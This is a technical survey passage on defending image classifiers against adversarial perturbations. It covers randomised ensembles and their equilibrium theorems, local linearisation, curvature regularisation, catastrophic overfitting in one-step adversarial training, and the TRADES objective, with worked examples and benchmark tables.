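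This leaves a strip on the class 1 side that contains only images of the other class. The defender's best response is to relabel the strip, and the old attack is then no longer the best one. Pinot and colleagues prove that the same happens from any starting point, so the game has no pure equilibrium, in which both sides play deterministically. They conclude that no deterministic defence can withstand every attack. The theorem shows that moving first puts a deterministic defender at a disadvantage, but not that the resulting risk has to be high.

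Their second theorem concerns a mixture that uses a classifier h₁ with probability α and a second classifier h₂ otherwise. Here h₁ can be any classifier, and h₂ is the best response to the best attack on h₁. If α is greater than both λ and 1 − λ, the attacker's best score is strictly lower against the mixture than against h₁ alone.

Suppose the penalty for altering an image is 0.3 and α is 0.8. Against h₁ alone, an attack on an image near the boundary always succeeds and scores 1 − 0.3 = 0.7. The same attack on the mixture fools h₁ but not h₂, so it scores 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5. The second classifier mislabels class 1 images already in the strip, and the attacker can push other images into the strip. But an attack that fools only h₂ succeeds with probability 0.2, which is less than the 0.3 penalty.

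The theorem depends on the penalty because the probability of using h₂ has to stay below λ. The improvement therefore shrinks along with λ, and at λ = 0 no value of α is permitted. Standard tests don't penalise changes within the perturbation ball, so the theorem doesn't apply to them. A mixture can still help there, as the coin example shows, but it doesn't outperform every deterministic classifier. In a toy example by Pinot and colleagues, the attacker can fool a plain classifier on eight points and an adversarially trained one on seven. When a fair coin chooses between the plain classifier and a best response, two attacks always work and nine work half the time, which gives 6.5 errors on average.

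Pinot and colleagues also trained a mixture that did better under their attacks than adversarial training, though they note that the method gives no certified accuracy. Dbouk and Shanbhag (2023) report in *On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations* that later work found such ensembles more vulnerable than first claimed.

### When the attacker also randomises

*Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game* (Meunier, Scetbon et al., 2021) drops the penalty and allows both the classifier and the attacker to randomise. In its example, half the data lies at 0 on a line and belongs to class −1. A quarter lies at −1 and a quarter at 1, and these belong to class +1. The attacker can move any point by up to 1. Classifier f₁ outputs +1 only to the left of −1/2, and f₂ outputs +1 only to the right of 1/2.

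Each classifier alone has a risk of 1. The attacker moves the outer points to 0, where both classifiers output −1, and moves the points at 0 to whichever side fools the classifier in use. If a fair coin chooses between f₁ and f₂, the outer points are still always misclassified, but moving a point at 0 to either side fools the chosen classifier only half the time. The risk falls to 1/2 × 1 + 1/2 × 1/2 = 3/4.

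If the attacker always moved the points at 0 to the right, the defender could switch to f₁ and cut the risk to 1/2. But if the attacker also tosses a coin to choose the direction, and the defender has only these two classifiers, neither side can improve by changing its strategy alone. The two randomised strategies therefore form a mixed equilibrium.

Meunier and colleagues prove a general version of this:

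min over μ of max over attacks of the expected loss = max over attacks of min over μ of the expected loss.

A defender who uses the best mixture of classifiers therefore loses nothing by moving first. Once the defender has fixed a mixture, some deterministic attack does as well as any randomised one.

The theorem requires the loss to be bounded and to take the higher value at any point where it jumps as the image changes. The 0-1 loss meets these conditions if the network is continuous and a tie between classes counts as an error. The theorem can therefore apply to a discontinuous loss, but a k-WTA network is not continuous and would need a separate check.

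The theorem guarantees an approximate equilibrium for any positive tolerance, but the minimum over μ may be a limit that no mixture reaches. An exact equilibrium exists if the defender chooses among finitely many classifiers. For infinitely many, Meunier and colleagues give a sufficient condition, part of which is that the loss takes the lower value wherever it jumps as the weights change. The 0-1 loss with ties counted as errors takes the higher value, so it doesn't meet that condition.

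Equality between the two sides doesn't mean that randomising helps. The best mixture is at least as good as the best deterministic classifier, but may be no better. Meunier and colleagues show that if two classes are more than 2ε apart, a deterministic classifier that assigns each input to the nearer class has a risk of 0. A change of 8/255 per pixel rarely alters what a person sees in a photograph, so ordinary image classes may well be that far apart. If they are, the ideal classifier needs no randomness, and mixtures are useful only because nobody knows how to train it.

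### A deterministic classifier from a larger family

A defender in the example on the line can do better than flipping the coin by always outputting −1. This is right for every point at 0, wherever the attacker moves it, and wrong for the rest, so the risk is 1/2 instead of 3/4. The constant classifier is a combination of f₁ and f₂, though it equals neither. It outputs +1 only where both do, and they never both output +1 at the same point.

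Gnecco Heredia and colleagues prove that with two classes, 0 and 1, a combination at least as good as the mixture always exists. Let h(x) be the probability that the mixture outputs class 1. For any threshold α between 0 and 1, let h_α be the deterministic classifier that outputs class 1 if h(x) > α. Then

R(h) ≥ ∫₀¹ R(h_α) dα ≥ the lowest R(h_α).

To see why, suppose the attacker can raise h to at most s on an image of class 0. The mixture errs with probability s. The deterministic classifier h_α errs only if α is below s, which holds for a fraction s of the thresholds. The average risk over the thresholds therefore equals the risk of the mixture, and at least one threshold has a risk no higher than the average. In the example, thresholds below 1/2 have a risk of 1 and higher ones have a risk of 1/2, so the average is 3/4.

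For a randomised ensemble, h_α is a weighted vote among the members. For a classifier that adds random noise to its input, h_α averages over the noise first, much like the smoothed classifiers used to obtain certificates.

The result mainly requires that there are only two classes and that the defender can use the threshold classifiers, which may lie outside the original family. A vote among linear classifiers, for instance, is generally not linear. Gnecco Heredia and colleagues give an example with four data points in which the best linear classifier has a risk of 1/3 and a coin flip between two linear classifiers has a risk of 1/4. Randomised ensembles bring no advantage if the family is closed under union and intersection. A closed family contains, for any two of its classifiers, the one that outputs class 1 where either does and the one that outputs class 1 where both do. The family of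 all possible classifiers is closed in this sense, but the family of networks with one fixed architecture need not be.

The theorem also doesn't identify the right threshold, which depends on the data. An ordinary averaged ensemble is not a safe substitute. Dbouk and Shanbhag construct two classifiers whose average has a higher risk than either one. Voting also requires running every member for each prediction, whereas a randomised ensemble runs only one, so randomising can still be attractive when computing power is limited.

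*Distributional Adversarial Loss* (2024) describes another way to remove the randomness, which is to make t random draws in advance, keep them, and always take the majority vote of the resulting classifiers. If each draw is right clearly more than half the time against any particular change, the chance that the majority is wrong falls exponentially with t. The required t therefore grows only with the logarithm of the number of possible changes, but it can still be large. With a radius of 8/255, each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image can take up to 17 levels, so there are up to 17^3072 possible changes, and the natural logarithm of that number is about 8,700. The method also gives no assurance in the coin example, where each draw is right exactly half the time.

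### More than two classes

With three or more classes, there is no single probability to compare with a threshold, and the best classifier may have to be random. For example, suppose three equally common images from three different classes lie at the corners of an equilateral triangle with sides of length 2, and the attacker can move each by an ℓ2 distance of up to 1.1. Any two of the perturbation balls overlap, but no point lies in all three.

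Suppose three equally likely images belong to different classes, and the balls of allowed perturbations around them overlap in pairs but share no common point. A deterministic classifier has to output one class at each point of an overlap, so it fails on at least one of the two images whose balls meet there. It can be robust on only one of the three images, and its risk is at least 2/3. A randomised classifier can toss a coin between the two possible classes in each overlap, which gives a risk of 1/2. This arrangement is impossible with ℓ∞ balls, because three that overlap in pairs always share a point. But a ring of five images, where each ball overlaps only its two neighbours, gives a risk of 3/5 for the best deterministic classifier and 1/2 for the randomised one.

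In *Unveiling the Role of Randomization in Multiclass Adversarial Classification*, Heredia, Sammut and colleagues (2025) study such cases systematically for data sets made up of separate points. They identify three structural conditions the data must meet for randomising to help, and construct several distributions on which it significantly reduces the best achievable risk. The gain in the triangle and the ring depends on overlapping perturbation balls, so it disappears if the classes are more than 2ε apart.

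### From the theorems to a trained network

All these results concern expected error, which is a natural measure when the attacker has one attempt per image. *On the Security of Randomized Defenses Against Adversarial Samples* (Sharad, Truong and colleagues, 2020) defines a security game with this restriction. Expected error is less reassuring if the attacker can resubmit the same image until the classifier's randomness produces a misclassification.

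The theorems also assume an optimal attacker, but the optimal attack is hard to find. Meunier and colleagues show that even for a mixture of linear classifiers, finding the change to the input that fools the most members amounts to finding the hyperplane with the fewest errors, the same NP-hard problem that makes training on the 0-1 loss difficult. *Robustness Verification for Classifier Ensembles* (2020) shows that it is also NP-hard for the defender to prove that a finite set of classifiers is robust to every randomised attack. An attack such as PGD therefore gives only a lower bound on the risk of a trained mixture.

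The same difficulty affects the search for good mixing probabilities. Meunier and colleagues give an algorithm that adjusts the probabilities of L given classifiers over T rounds, and they prove that its best mixture comes within

2δ + 2M√L / √T

of the lowest possible risk on the training data. Here M is the largest possible loss, and δ is how far the attack in each round may fall short of the optimal one. With ten classifiers and the 0-1 loss, about 16,000 rounds bring the second term down to 0.05. The first term requires an attack with a known δ, and for deep networks PGD doesn't provide one.

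## Local linearisation: training the loss to be nearly straight

Discontinuous and randomised defences are meant to make the attacker's search harder. In *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization*, Qin, Martens and colleagues instead make the search easier, but train the network so that even a thorough search finds few adversarial examples. If the loss is linear in the image throughout the perturbation ball, its gradient is the same everywhere there. One gradient then shows which way to move every pixel, and a single step to a corner of the ball reaches the worst perturbation.

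This would help the trainer in two ways. Adversarial training spends most of its computing time on the search, because each PGD step needs another backward pass through the network, so a search of one or two steps is much faster. Gradient masking also could not occur, because it requires a point in the ball where the loss is far higher than the gradient predicts, and a straight line has no such point.

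### The gap between the loss and a straight line

For a change δ to the image x, the gradient predicts a loss of ℓ(x) + δ·∇ℓ(x), where the product adds up each pixel's change times its slope. The size of the error in this prediction is

g(δ) = |ℓ(x+δ) − ℓ(x) − δ·∇ℓ(x)|,

and the local linearity measure is the largest error in the ball:

γ(ε, x) = max over δ in the ball of g(δ).

To connect γ with robustness, Qin and colleagues split the change in the loss into the predicted part and the rest:

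ℓ(x+δ) − ℓ(x) = δ·∇ℓ(x) + [ℓ(x+δ) − ℓ(x) − δ·∇ℓ(x)].

The bracket has size g(δ), which is at most γ. Taking absolute values gives, for every δ in the ball,

|ℓ(x+δ) − ℓ(x)| ≤ |δ·∇ℓ(x)| + γ(ε, x).

In the two-pixel example from the first section, the cross-entropy at (120, 120) is 0.44. For the worst change of 8 per pixel, the gradient predicts a rise of 0.34, to 0.78. The true loss there is 0.89, so the gap is 0.11, which is also the value of γ. The true class's lead is exactly linear in the pixels, but the logarithm in the cross-entropy makes the loss curve slightly.

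The bound is almost a certificate. A cross-entropy below log 2, or about 0.69, means that the true class has more than half the probability, so the label is right. Under an ℓ∞ limit of ε, |δ·∇ℓ(x)| is at most ε times the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries, which takes one gradient to compute. If ℓ(x), this product and γ added up to less than 0.69, no attack within that limit could succeed on the image. But γ is itself a maximum over the whole ball, and Qin and colleagues estimate it with 50 steps of PGD, which may underestimate the maximum but cannot exceed it.

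### One training step

The training objective adds two penalties to the ordinary loss:

E[ ℓ(x) + λ·γ(ε, x) + μ·|δ*·∇ℓ(x)| ].

Here δ* is the change at which the gap is largest, and λ and μ set the strength of the penalties. The first penalty straightens the loss and the second flattens it. One training step goes as follows:

1. Draw a batch of images and compute the ordinary loss and its gradient with respect to the pixels.
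2. Pick a random δ in the ball for each image. The search can't start at δ = 0, because both the gap and its slope are zero there.
3. Move δ in the direction that widens the gap, project it back into the ball, and repeat M times.
4. Add the two penalties, computed at the final δ, to the ordinary loss.
5. Adjust the weights to reduce the total.

The search in step 3 resembles a PGD attack, except that it maximises the loss's distance from the straight line, above or below, instead of the loss itself. Qin and colleagues used M = 2 for their main ImageNet network but 10 and 15 for their two main CIFAR-10 networks, so the saving in computing time applies mostly to ImageNet.

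### Whether a small γ is enough

A straight line can be steep, so a small γ doesn't generally make a network robust. Qin and colleagues argue that it does for cross-entropy, because the slope and the curvature of this loss both come from changes in the logits. They start from a quadratic approximation:

ℓ(x+δ) = ℓ(x) + δ·∇ℓ(x) + ½ δᵀGδ + e(δ).

G is the generalised Gauss-Newton matrix. It includes the curvature of the cross-entropy as a function of the logits, but treats the logits themselves as linear in the image. Whatever this leaves out goes into the error term e(δ). The curvature term ½ δᵀGδ can be no larger than γ + |e(δ)|, and the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality then limits the slope:

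|δ·∇ℓ(x)| ≤ √[ (2 / p_y) · (γ + |e(δ)|) ].

If the true class has probability p_y = 0.9 and the error term is zero, γ = 0.1 limits the slope term to 0.47, and γ = 0.01 limits it to 0.15. The limit is loose when p_y is small, because the cross-entropy of a badly misclassified image is close to a steep straight line.

The argument works only if the error e(δ) is small, but no term in the objective keeps it small, and it can be large if the logits bend sharply inside the ball. Qin and colleagues tested the claim by removing the second penalty. Accuracy under their strongest attack fell only from 51.1% to 49.4% on CIFAR-10. On ImageNet it fell from 47.0% to 41.3%, barely above the 39.7% they got from adversarial training. A small γ was therefore nearly sufficient on CIFAR-10, but most of the improvement on ImageNet depended on the second penalty.

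### The results of 2019

Qin and colleagues first measured γ during ordinary adversarial training on CIFAR-10 at a radius of 8/255. With one or two PGD steps per batch, γ was around 10 and the trained networks had a robust accuracy of 0%. With four or more steps, γ was around 0.1 and robust accuracy was about 46%. Going from four steps to sixteen added only 0.2 percentage points.

They then trained with γ as the only penalty, using the same small number of steps to search for the largest gap. The strongest attack in this test targeted each wrong class in turn and started from 20 random points.

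| Training | Search steps | Accuracy on unaltered images | Accuracy under the strongest attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | 1 | 88.5% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial | 2 | 76.6% | 0.0% |
| Linearisation | 1 | 93.0% | 1.6% |
| Linearisation | 2 | 90.5% | 44.5% |

With two steps, linearisation also reduced γ to roughly the level that adversarial training reached with 20 steps. One step was not enough, so the method still needs a search for bad perturbations, but a shorter one.

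On ImageNet, Qin and colleagues attacked the first 1,000 test images.

| Radius | Training | Search steps | Accuracy on unaltered images | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4/255 | Adversarial | 30 | 69.2% | 39.7% |
| 4/255 | Linearisation | 2 | 72.7% | 47.0% |
| 16/255 | Adversarial | 30 | 64.1% | 6.3% |
| 16/255 | Linearisation | 10 | 51.2% | 6.1% |

At 4/255, training took 7 hours with linearisation and 36 hours with adversarial training, on the same number of processors. Linearisation's lead of 7.3 points is well beyond chance, since the standard error on 1,000 images is about 1.6 points for each figure. At 16/255, linearisation was no more robust than adversarial training, and its accuracy on unaltered images was 13 points lower. Qin and colleagues suspect that this radius is too large for a fair test, because the attacks visibly erased objects and added faint new ones.

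On CIFAR-10, the best network trained with local linearisation kept 52.8% accuracy under the strongest attack. With the same architecture and activation, TRADES kept 50.5% and adversarial training 49.8%. The developers of TRADES had released a network with a different architecture, which kept 52.6%, so local linearisation improved on the best earlier result by only 0.2 percentage points.

If a loss is nearly straight, a weak attack should do almost as well as a strong one. When Qin and colleagues strengthened their attack on CIFAR-10, accuracy fell from 54.4% to 48.8% for an adversarially trained network and from 53.3% to 51.1% for a linearised one. The less robust network had therefore looked more robust under the weak attack. The linearised network's smaller drop suggests that linearisation allows less gradient masking. However, all of these attacks followed gradients, so a query attack,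 which uses only the network's outputs, would have been a more independent check.

### Curvature regularisation

The idea of straightening the loss came partly from earlier work on its curvature. In *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa*, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2018) briefly trained a normally trained ResNet-18 further on adversarial examples and found that its loss became much less curved. One-step and 20-step attacks then did almost equally well. At a radius of 4/255, the network was 61.0% accurate under the fast gradient sign method (FGSM) and 56.9% under 20-step PGD, compared with 38.0% and 0.2% before the extra training.

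They also derived bounds for a loss that is exactly quadratic near the image. Let ∇ℓ be its gradient, ν its largest curvature in any direction, and c the amount by which the loss must rise before the answer changes. The smallest ℓ2 change r* that fools the network then satisfies

‖r*‖ ≥ (‖∇ℓ‖ / ν) · ( √(1 + 2νc/‖∇ℓ‖²) − 1 ).

With ‖∇ℓ‖ and c both equal to 1, this lower limit is close to 1 for a nearly straight loss, 0.5 for a curvature of 4, and 0.33 for a curvature of 12. The decision boundary can therefore be closer when the loss is more curved, even if the loss and its gradient at the image stay the same. The limit also rises as the gradient gets smaller, but Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues warn that training for small gradients can cause gradient masking, which makes a model seem more robust than it is.

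Their method, curvature regularisation (CURE), penalises the difference between two gradients:

‖∇ℓ(x + hz) − ∇ℓ(x)‖².

The loss is likely to curve strongly in the direction z, and h sets the distance between the two points. This distance cannot be tiny because the logits of a ReLU network are piecewise linear, so their second derivative is zero almost everywhere and gives no information about the bends further out. CURE needs no search, whereas linearisation searches the ball for the largest gap.

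At 8/255, CURE achieved 36.3% accuracy under 20-step PGD with ResNet-18 and 41.4% with a wide ResNet, compared with 43.7% and 45.8% for adversarial training. Under Qin and colleagues' strongest attack, one wide ResNet trained with CURE kept 37.6% accuracy, while their own version of CURE, with a smooth activation and a different training schedule, kept 45.4%. The activation and training schedule can therefore matter as much as the choice between two penalties.

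### Catastrophic overfitting

The form of adversarial training that takes the least compute attacks each batch with a single FGSM step. Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020) point out in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* that this step finds the worst perturbation if the gradient is constant throughout the ball. But the gradient can lose this property during training. They tracked a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, and around epoch 23 its accuracy under PGD fell from 40.1% to 0.0%. At the same time, its accuracy under FGSM jumped from 43.5% to 86.7%, and the gradients at neighbouring points no longer pointed in similar directions. Researchers call this sudden collapse in PGD accuracy catastrophic overfitting.

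The collapse is possible because FGSM always moves the full distance ε. Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues (2026), in *SORA*, show that a network can learn to keep its loss low at that distance while the loss stays high at shorter distances. A network they trained at 8/255 was unexpectedly accurate against FGSM steps of 6/255, but much less accurate against steps of only 2/255. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) reports that a few "abnormal" adversarial examples, for which the attack lowers the loss instead of raising it, appear before the collapse and give some warning of it.

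One common remedy is to start FGSM from a random point in the ball. Andriushchenko and Flammarion found that this raised the largest radius at which training worked from 6/255 to 9/255, but at 10/255 robust accuracy was 0%. They attribute the benefit to a smaller average perturbation, over which the straight-line approximation is more accurate. Plain FGSM with its step cut from 8/255 to 7/255 reached 45.4% robust accuracy, about the same as the 45.6% with a random start.

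Their alternative, GradAlign, keeps the loss straight with the penalty

1 − cos[ ∇ℓ(x), ∇ℓ(x + η) ],

where η is a random change within the ball. The penalty is zero if the two gradients point the same way. Like linearisation and CURE, GradAlign requires the trainer to differentiate a gradient, which makes each pass about three times as long as in plain FGSM training.

Abad Rocamora, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Local Linearity Regularization to Overcome Catastrophic Overfitting*, avoid this cost with a penalty called ELLE, which needs only values of the loss. It uses two random points a and b in the ball and a random point between them:

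[ ℓ((1−α)a + αb) − (1−α)ℓ(a) − αℓ(b) ]².

ELLE's penalty is zero where the loss is linear. A CIFAR-10 training run took 6.3 minutes with ELLE, 15.9 with GradAlign and 5.1 with plain FGSM. ELLE also prevented the collapse in robustness in some cases where other remedies only delayed it. After 200 epochs at a radius of 26/255, a wide ResNet trained with N-FGSM, which adds extra noise before the step, had 0% accuracy under PGD, while one trained with ELLE had 14.3%.

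GradAlign and ELLE both test random points, so a low penalty means the loss is straight on average. But the bound with γ depends on the worst point in the ball, and a narrow peak that random sampling rarely hits would barely affect either penalty. *Local Linearity and Double Descent in Catastrophic Overfitting* (2021) concludes from experiments on a simple network that high local linearity may be enough to prevent the collapse, but that training can also avoid the collapse without it.

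### Scores under AutoAttack

Many of the early results for these methods relied on PGD, which tends to overstate their robustness. Li and Yu (2022), in *Stable and Efficient Adversarial Training through Local Linearization*, combined one-step training with a penalty on the gap g(δ). Their best CIFAR-10 network kept 50.9% accuracy under 50-step PGD but 45.8% under AutoAttack, just below the 46.4% they measured for TRADES. A one-step method in *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) had a larger drop, from 51.3% under PGD to 42.4% under AutoAttack.

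Abad Rocamora and colleagues compared several penalties using the same one-step attack and the same short training schedule. At 8/255, accuracy under AutoAttack was 44.7% for GradAlign, 44.3% for an adaptive version of ELLE, 43.6% for CURE and 42.2% for a simplified linearisation penalty that used a random δ instead of searching for the worst one. Ten-step adversarial training reached 47.0%. At 16/255, the one-step methods scored between 16.9% and 18.3%, and ten-step training scored 24.8%. Straightening the loss prevented the collapse, but accuracy remained below that of ten-step training, especially at the larger radius.

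In *FastAT Benchmark*, Pan and Yao (2026) retrained more than twenty methods three times each, with identical architectures and schedules. From each run they kept the version of the network that was most accurate under ten-step PGD on held-out images. The table shows the mean accuracy of these versions under AutoAttack. LIET is a one-step method that removes label information during training.

| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny-ImageNet | Training time on CIFAR-10 |
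|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD training with weight averaging | 50.5% | 26.9% | 19.8% | 7,027 s |
| GradAlign | 48.0% | 25.4% | 17.9% | 5,612 s |
| ELLE | 32.5% | 21.2% | 18.8% | 2,943 s |
| LIET | 50.0% | 26.6% | 19.9% | 2,605 s |

GradAlign came within about two points of PGD training on all three datasets. But it saved little time on CIFAR-10 and took longer than PGD training on Tiny-ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet. ELLE's results on CIFAR-10 had a standard deviation of 25.3 points. That spread would fit two runs near 47% and one near 3%, so its penalty, which was designed to prevent the collapse, probably failed in one run out of three. ELLE's mean under 50-step PGD was still 47.2%, so testing with that attack alone would not have revealed most of the damage.

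Other datasets can be harder than CIFAR-10. Teymourian and colleagues let the straightness of the loss set the length of the attack step. Their method, SORA, compares the gradient g before the step with the gradient g′ after it:

v = sign(g)·g′ / ‖g‖₁, step = 0.02 / (1 − v).

If the gradient hasn't changed, v is 1 and the step has its maximum length of 2ε, or 16/255. If v is 0.5, the step is about 10/255. SORA uses a running average of v from earlier batches, so it needs no extra gradients. It draws each pixel's step at random between zero and the computed length.

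On CIFAR-10, SORA kept its step at the maximum for almost all of training, but on PathMNIST, a collection of medical images, it had to keep adjusting the step. SORA's accuracy on PathMNIST under AutoAttack was 35.5%, compared with 1.9% for both N-FGSM and a method that penalises abnormal adversarial examples. On ImageNet-100, a hundred-class subset of ImageNet, the three methods scored 18.6%, 15.5% and 17.2% respectively. Teymourian and colleagues ran every method with one fixed configuration. When they retuned the older methods, they found no settings that worked well on both PathMNIST and CIFAR-10. Success on CIFAR-10 is therefore weak evidence that a one-step method will keep the loss straight on other datasets.

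### The smoothness condition

Deriving the bound requires only that the loss has a gradient at the original image, but Qin and colleagues require a smooth loss, so they replace ReLU with softplus, log(1 + eᶻ). This choice can affect robustness by itself. Under their strongest attack, adversarial training with one wide ResNet architecture kept 49.8% accuracy with softplus and 46.9% with ReLU, although the activation made almost no difference for TRADES.

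The later one-step methods also work with ReLU networks, although Abad Rocamora and colleagues acknowledge that curvature is undefined for these networks. Andriushchenko and Flammarion found that the straight-line approximation still improved in ReLU networks as the perturbation got smaller. This is plausible because a kink changes the slope of the loss but leaves the loss continuous. The approximation does not improve this way at a jump, because a straight line must miss the loss on one side by at least half the jump's height, however small the perturbation ball around the jump.

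## TRADES: replacing a loss that jumps by one that does not

TRADES starts from the 0-1 loss, unlike local linearisation, which trains the network so that its cross-entropy loss is nearly linear in the input. The 0-1 loss jumps and is in general NP-hard to minimise, so Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, derive a continuous upper bound on the error under attack and train the network to lower that bound.

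### Natural error and boundary error

Suppose there are two classes, +1 and −1, and the network computes a score f(x) whose sign is its answer. The natural error R_nat is the share of unaltered images that the network gets wrong. The robust error R_rob is the share for which at least one point in the perturbation ball gets the wrong answer. The difference is the boundary error R_bdy, the share of images that the network classifies correctly but that lie within ε of a place where its answer changes:

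R_rob = R_nat + R_bdy.

To show that the two parts can conflict, Zhang and colleagues spread data evenly over the interval from 0 to 1 and divide the interval into stripes of width ε that alternate between class −1 and class +1.

| Classifier | Natural error | Boundary error | Robust error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows every stripe | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Always answers +1 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |

The classifier that follows the stripes makes no errors on unaltered data, but an attacker can push any point into a neighbouring stripe. A classifier that always answers +1 is wrong half the time, and no attack can raise its error rate.

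The conflict depends on the stripes being narrow. Meunier and colleagues showed that a classifier with zero robust error exists if the classes are more than 2ε apart, so the example doesn't prove that a trade-off is unavoidable for ordinary photographs.

### Calibrated surrogates

A surrogate loss φ replaces the 0-1 loss with a function of f(x)·y, which is positive when the answer is right. If a point belongs to class +1 with probability η, the expected surrogate loss of a score α there is

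C_η(α) = η·φ(α) + (1 − η)·φ(−α).

Let H(η) be the lowest expected surrogate loss over all scores, and H⁻(η) the lowest over scores that are zero or favour the less likely class. The surrogate is classification-calibrated if H⁻(η) > H(η) whenever η differs from 1/2, which means that any score that fails to favour the more likely class has an expected loss above the minimum.

The hinge loss, φ(α) = max(1 − α, 0), is calibrated. For example, when η = 0.8, the best score is 1, which has an expected loss of 0.4. The best score at or below zero is 0, which has an expected loss of 1, so every score in that range has an expected loss at least 0.6 above the minimum.

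A function ψ describes this extra surrogate loss in general. It is the largest convex function for which ψ(t) never exceeds H⁻(η) − H(η) at η = (1 + t)/2. For the hinge loss, ψ(t) = t, and for the exponential loss e^(−α), ψ(t) = 1 − √(1 − t²). The inverse of ψ converts extra surrogate loss into a limit on extra errors. If a network's average surrogate loss is 0.02 above the minimum, its natural error is at most 2 percentage points above its own minimum with the hinge loss, but could be up to 20 points above with the exponential loss.

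### The bound

Theorem 3.1 applies to any calibrated, non-negative surrogate with φ(0) ≥ 1, any λ > 0, any data distribution and any measurable f, which need not be continuous:

R_rob(f) − R*_nat ≤ ψ⁻¹( R_φ(f) − R*_φ ) + E[ max over x′ in the ball of φ( f(x′)·f(x) / λ ) ].

R_φ is the average surrogate loss, and a star marks the lowest value any classifier can reach. The first term on the right limits the avoidable natural error. The second term, which measures how far the score can move within the ball, limits the boundary error.

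Zhang and colleagues derive the second term by noting that the boundary error is at most the probability that some x′ in the ball is classified differently from x. If the classifications differ, f(x′)·f(x) is not positive and the usual surrogates are at least 1, so the surrogate is never smaller than the 0-1 quantity it replaces.

With the hinge loss, λ = 1 and a score of 2 on the original image, the surrogate starts at 0. If the attacker lowers the score to 0.3, the answer stays the same, so the 0-1 quantity is still 0, but the surrogate rises to 0.4. At a score of −0.1, the answer has flipped and the surrogate is 1.2. Because the surrogate starts rising before the answer flips, its gradient can guide training before then.

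Theorem 3.2 shows that no smaller bound of this form holds for every distribution and classifier. If φ approaches 0 as its argument grows, then for any excess error between 0 and 1 there are a distribution, a score function and a λ that bring the two sides of the bound arbitrarily close. But the proof uses only two data points and a score that is negative everywhere. The classifier therefore always gives the same answer, so the boundary error is zero, and a small λ makes the second term almost vanish. The proof shows that the first term can't be improved in general, but not that the second term closely tracks the boundary error.

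Zhang and colleagues also compared the two sides of the inequality on the digits 1 and 3 from MNIST, at a radius of 0.1. With λ = 2, the robust error was 0.57% and the bound was about 1.24%. The gap is small in absolute terms, but the bound is about twice the error on a very easy task. They estimated the maximum with 20-step PGD, so the computed bound is not a certificate.

### The training objective

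For more than two classes, the objective is

min over θ of E[ CE(p(x), y) + β · max over x′ in the ball of KL( p(x) ‖ p(x′) ) ], with β = 1/λ.

Here p(x) lists the network's class probabilities. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, Σ_j p_j(x) · log[ p_j(x) / p_j(x′) ], measures how much p(x) and p(x′) differ and is zero if they are identical.

Zhang and colleagues call the extension to many classes a heuristic. They also leave out ψ⁻¹ and move λ outside the loss. The theorem therefore motivates this objective but doesn't bound the error of a ten-class network trained with it.

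Suppose a two-class network gives the true class a probability of 0.9 on the original image and 0.6 on the altered one. The cross-entropy on the original is 0.11 and the divergence is 0.23, so the total is 0.33 for β = 1 and 1.46 for β = 6. The divergence doesn't depend on the label, so unlabelled images can also contribute to it. It is zero if the network gives the same wrong answer with the same confidence throughout the ball, and only the cross-entropy corrects that error.

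One training step goes as follows:

1. Draw a batch of images and compute the class probabilities for each.
2. Add a tiny amount of Gaussian noise to each image. The divergence has zero gradient at the original image, so the search can't start there.
3. Use PGD to raise the divergence as far as possible within the ball. On CIFAR-10, Zhang and colleagues took ten steps of 0.007 within a radius of 0.031.
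4. Add β times the final divergence to the cross-entropy on the original images.
5. Adjust the weights to reduce the total.

A larger β gives more weight to stable predictions and less to accuracy on unaltered images. In the striped example, a β near zero produces the classifier that follows every stripe, and a very large β produces the one that always outputs +1. With ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the balance shifts gradually as β increases.

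| β | Accuracy on unaltered images | Accuracy under 20-step PGD |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.3% | 26.5% |
| 1 | 87.0% | 44.7% |
| 3 | 83.8% | 49.7% |
| 5 | 81.7% | 50.6% |

Raising β from 3 to 5 lowers accuracy on unaltered images by about two points and raises accuracy under attack by one. On MNIST, raising β from 0.1 to 5 lowered accuracy on unaltered images by only a quarter of a point and raised accuracy under attack by 4.6 points.

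With β = 6 and a larger network (a wide ResNet), TRADES reached 56.6% accuracy under 20-step PGD, compared with 47.0% for the network by Mądry and colleagues. An early version of RobustBench, a public leaderboard of robust models, lists the same two networks at 53.1% and 44.0% under AutoAttack. PGD had overstated both accuracies by about three points, but TRADES still led by nine.

Two other tests suggest that this lead doesn't come from gradient masking. The TRADES network kept 70.1% accuracy on adversarial examples made for an adversarially trained network, so attacks using its own gradients were more effective, as expected if its gradients aren't masked. Zhang and colleagues also won the NeurIPS 2018 Adversarial Vision Challenge, which had about 2,000 submissions and let attackers see only the defences' predicted labels. On average, fooling the winning entry required ℓ2 changes 11.4% larger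 than fooling the runner-up.

### Comparison with local linearisation

TRADES penalises a change in the prediction, while local linearisation penalises both the loss's departure from a straight line and the change in loss that the line predicts. If the TRADES penalty really is zero at a correctly classified image, no attack within the ball can succeed there. An attack can still succeed when the linearity gap is zero, because the loss can be linear and still rise steeply.

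Both methods search the ball for the worst point, which is the one with the largest divergence for TRADES and the largest gap for linearisation. The TRADES search takes about as much computation as the one in ordinary adversarial training, which Zhang and colleagues put at more than ten times the computation of training without attacks. Linearisation can use a shorter search, but it has to differentiate a gradient, which TRADES avoids.

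*Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization* compares the methods on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, using the same Wide-ResNet-28-8 with softplus activations. The attacks get stronger from left to right.

| Training | Unaltered images | 20-step attack | Untargeted attack | Attack on every wrong class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | 85.1% | 56.8% | 54.0% | 48.8% |
| TRADES | 87.4% | 51.6% | 50.5% | 49.5% |
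| Linearisation | 86.8% | 54.2% | 53.0% | 51.1% |

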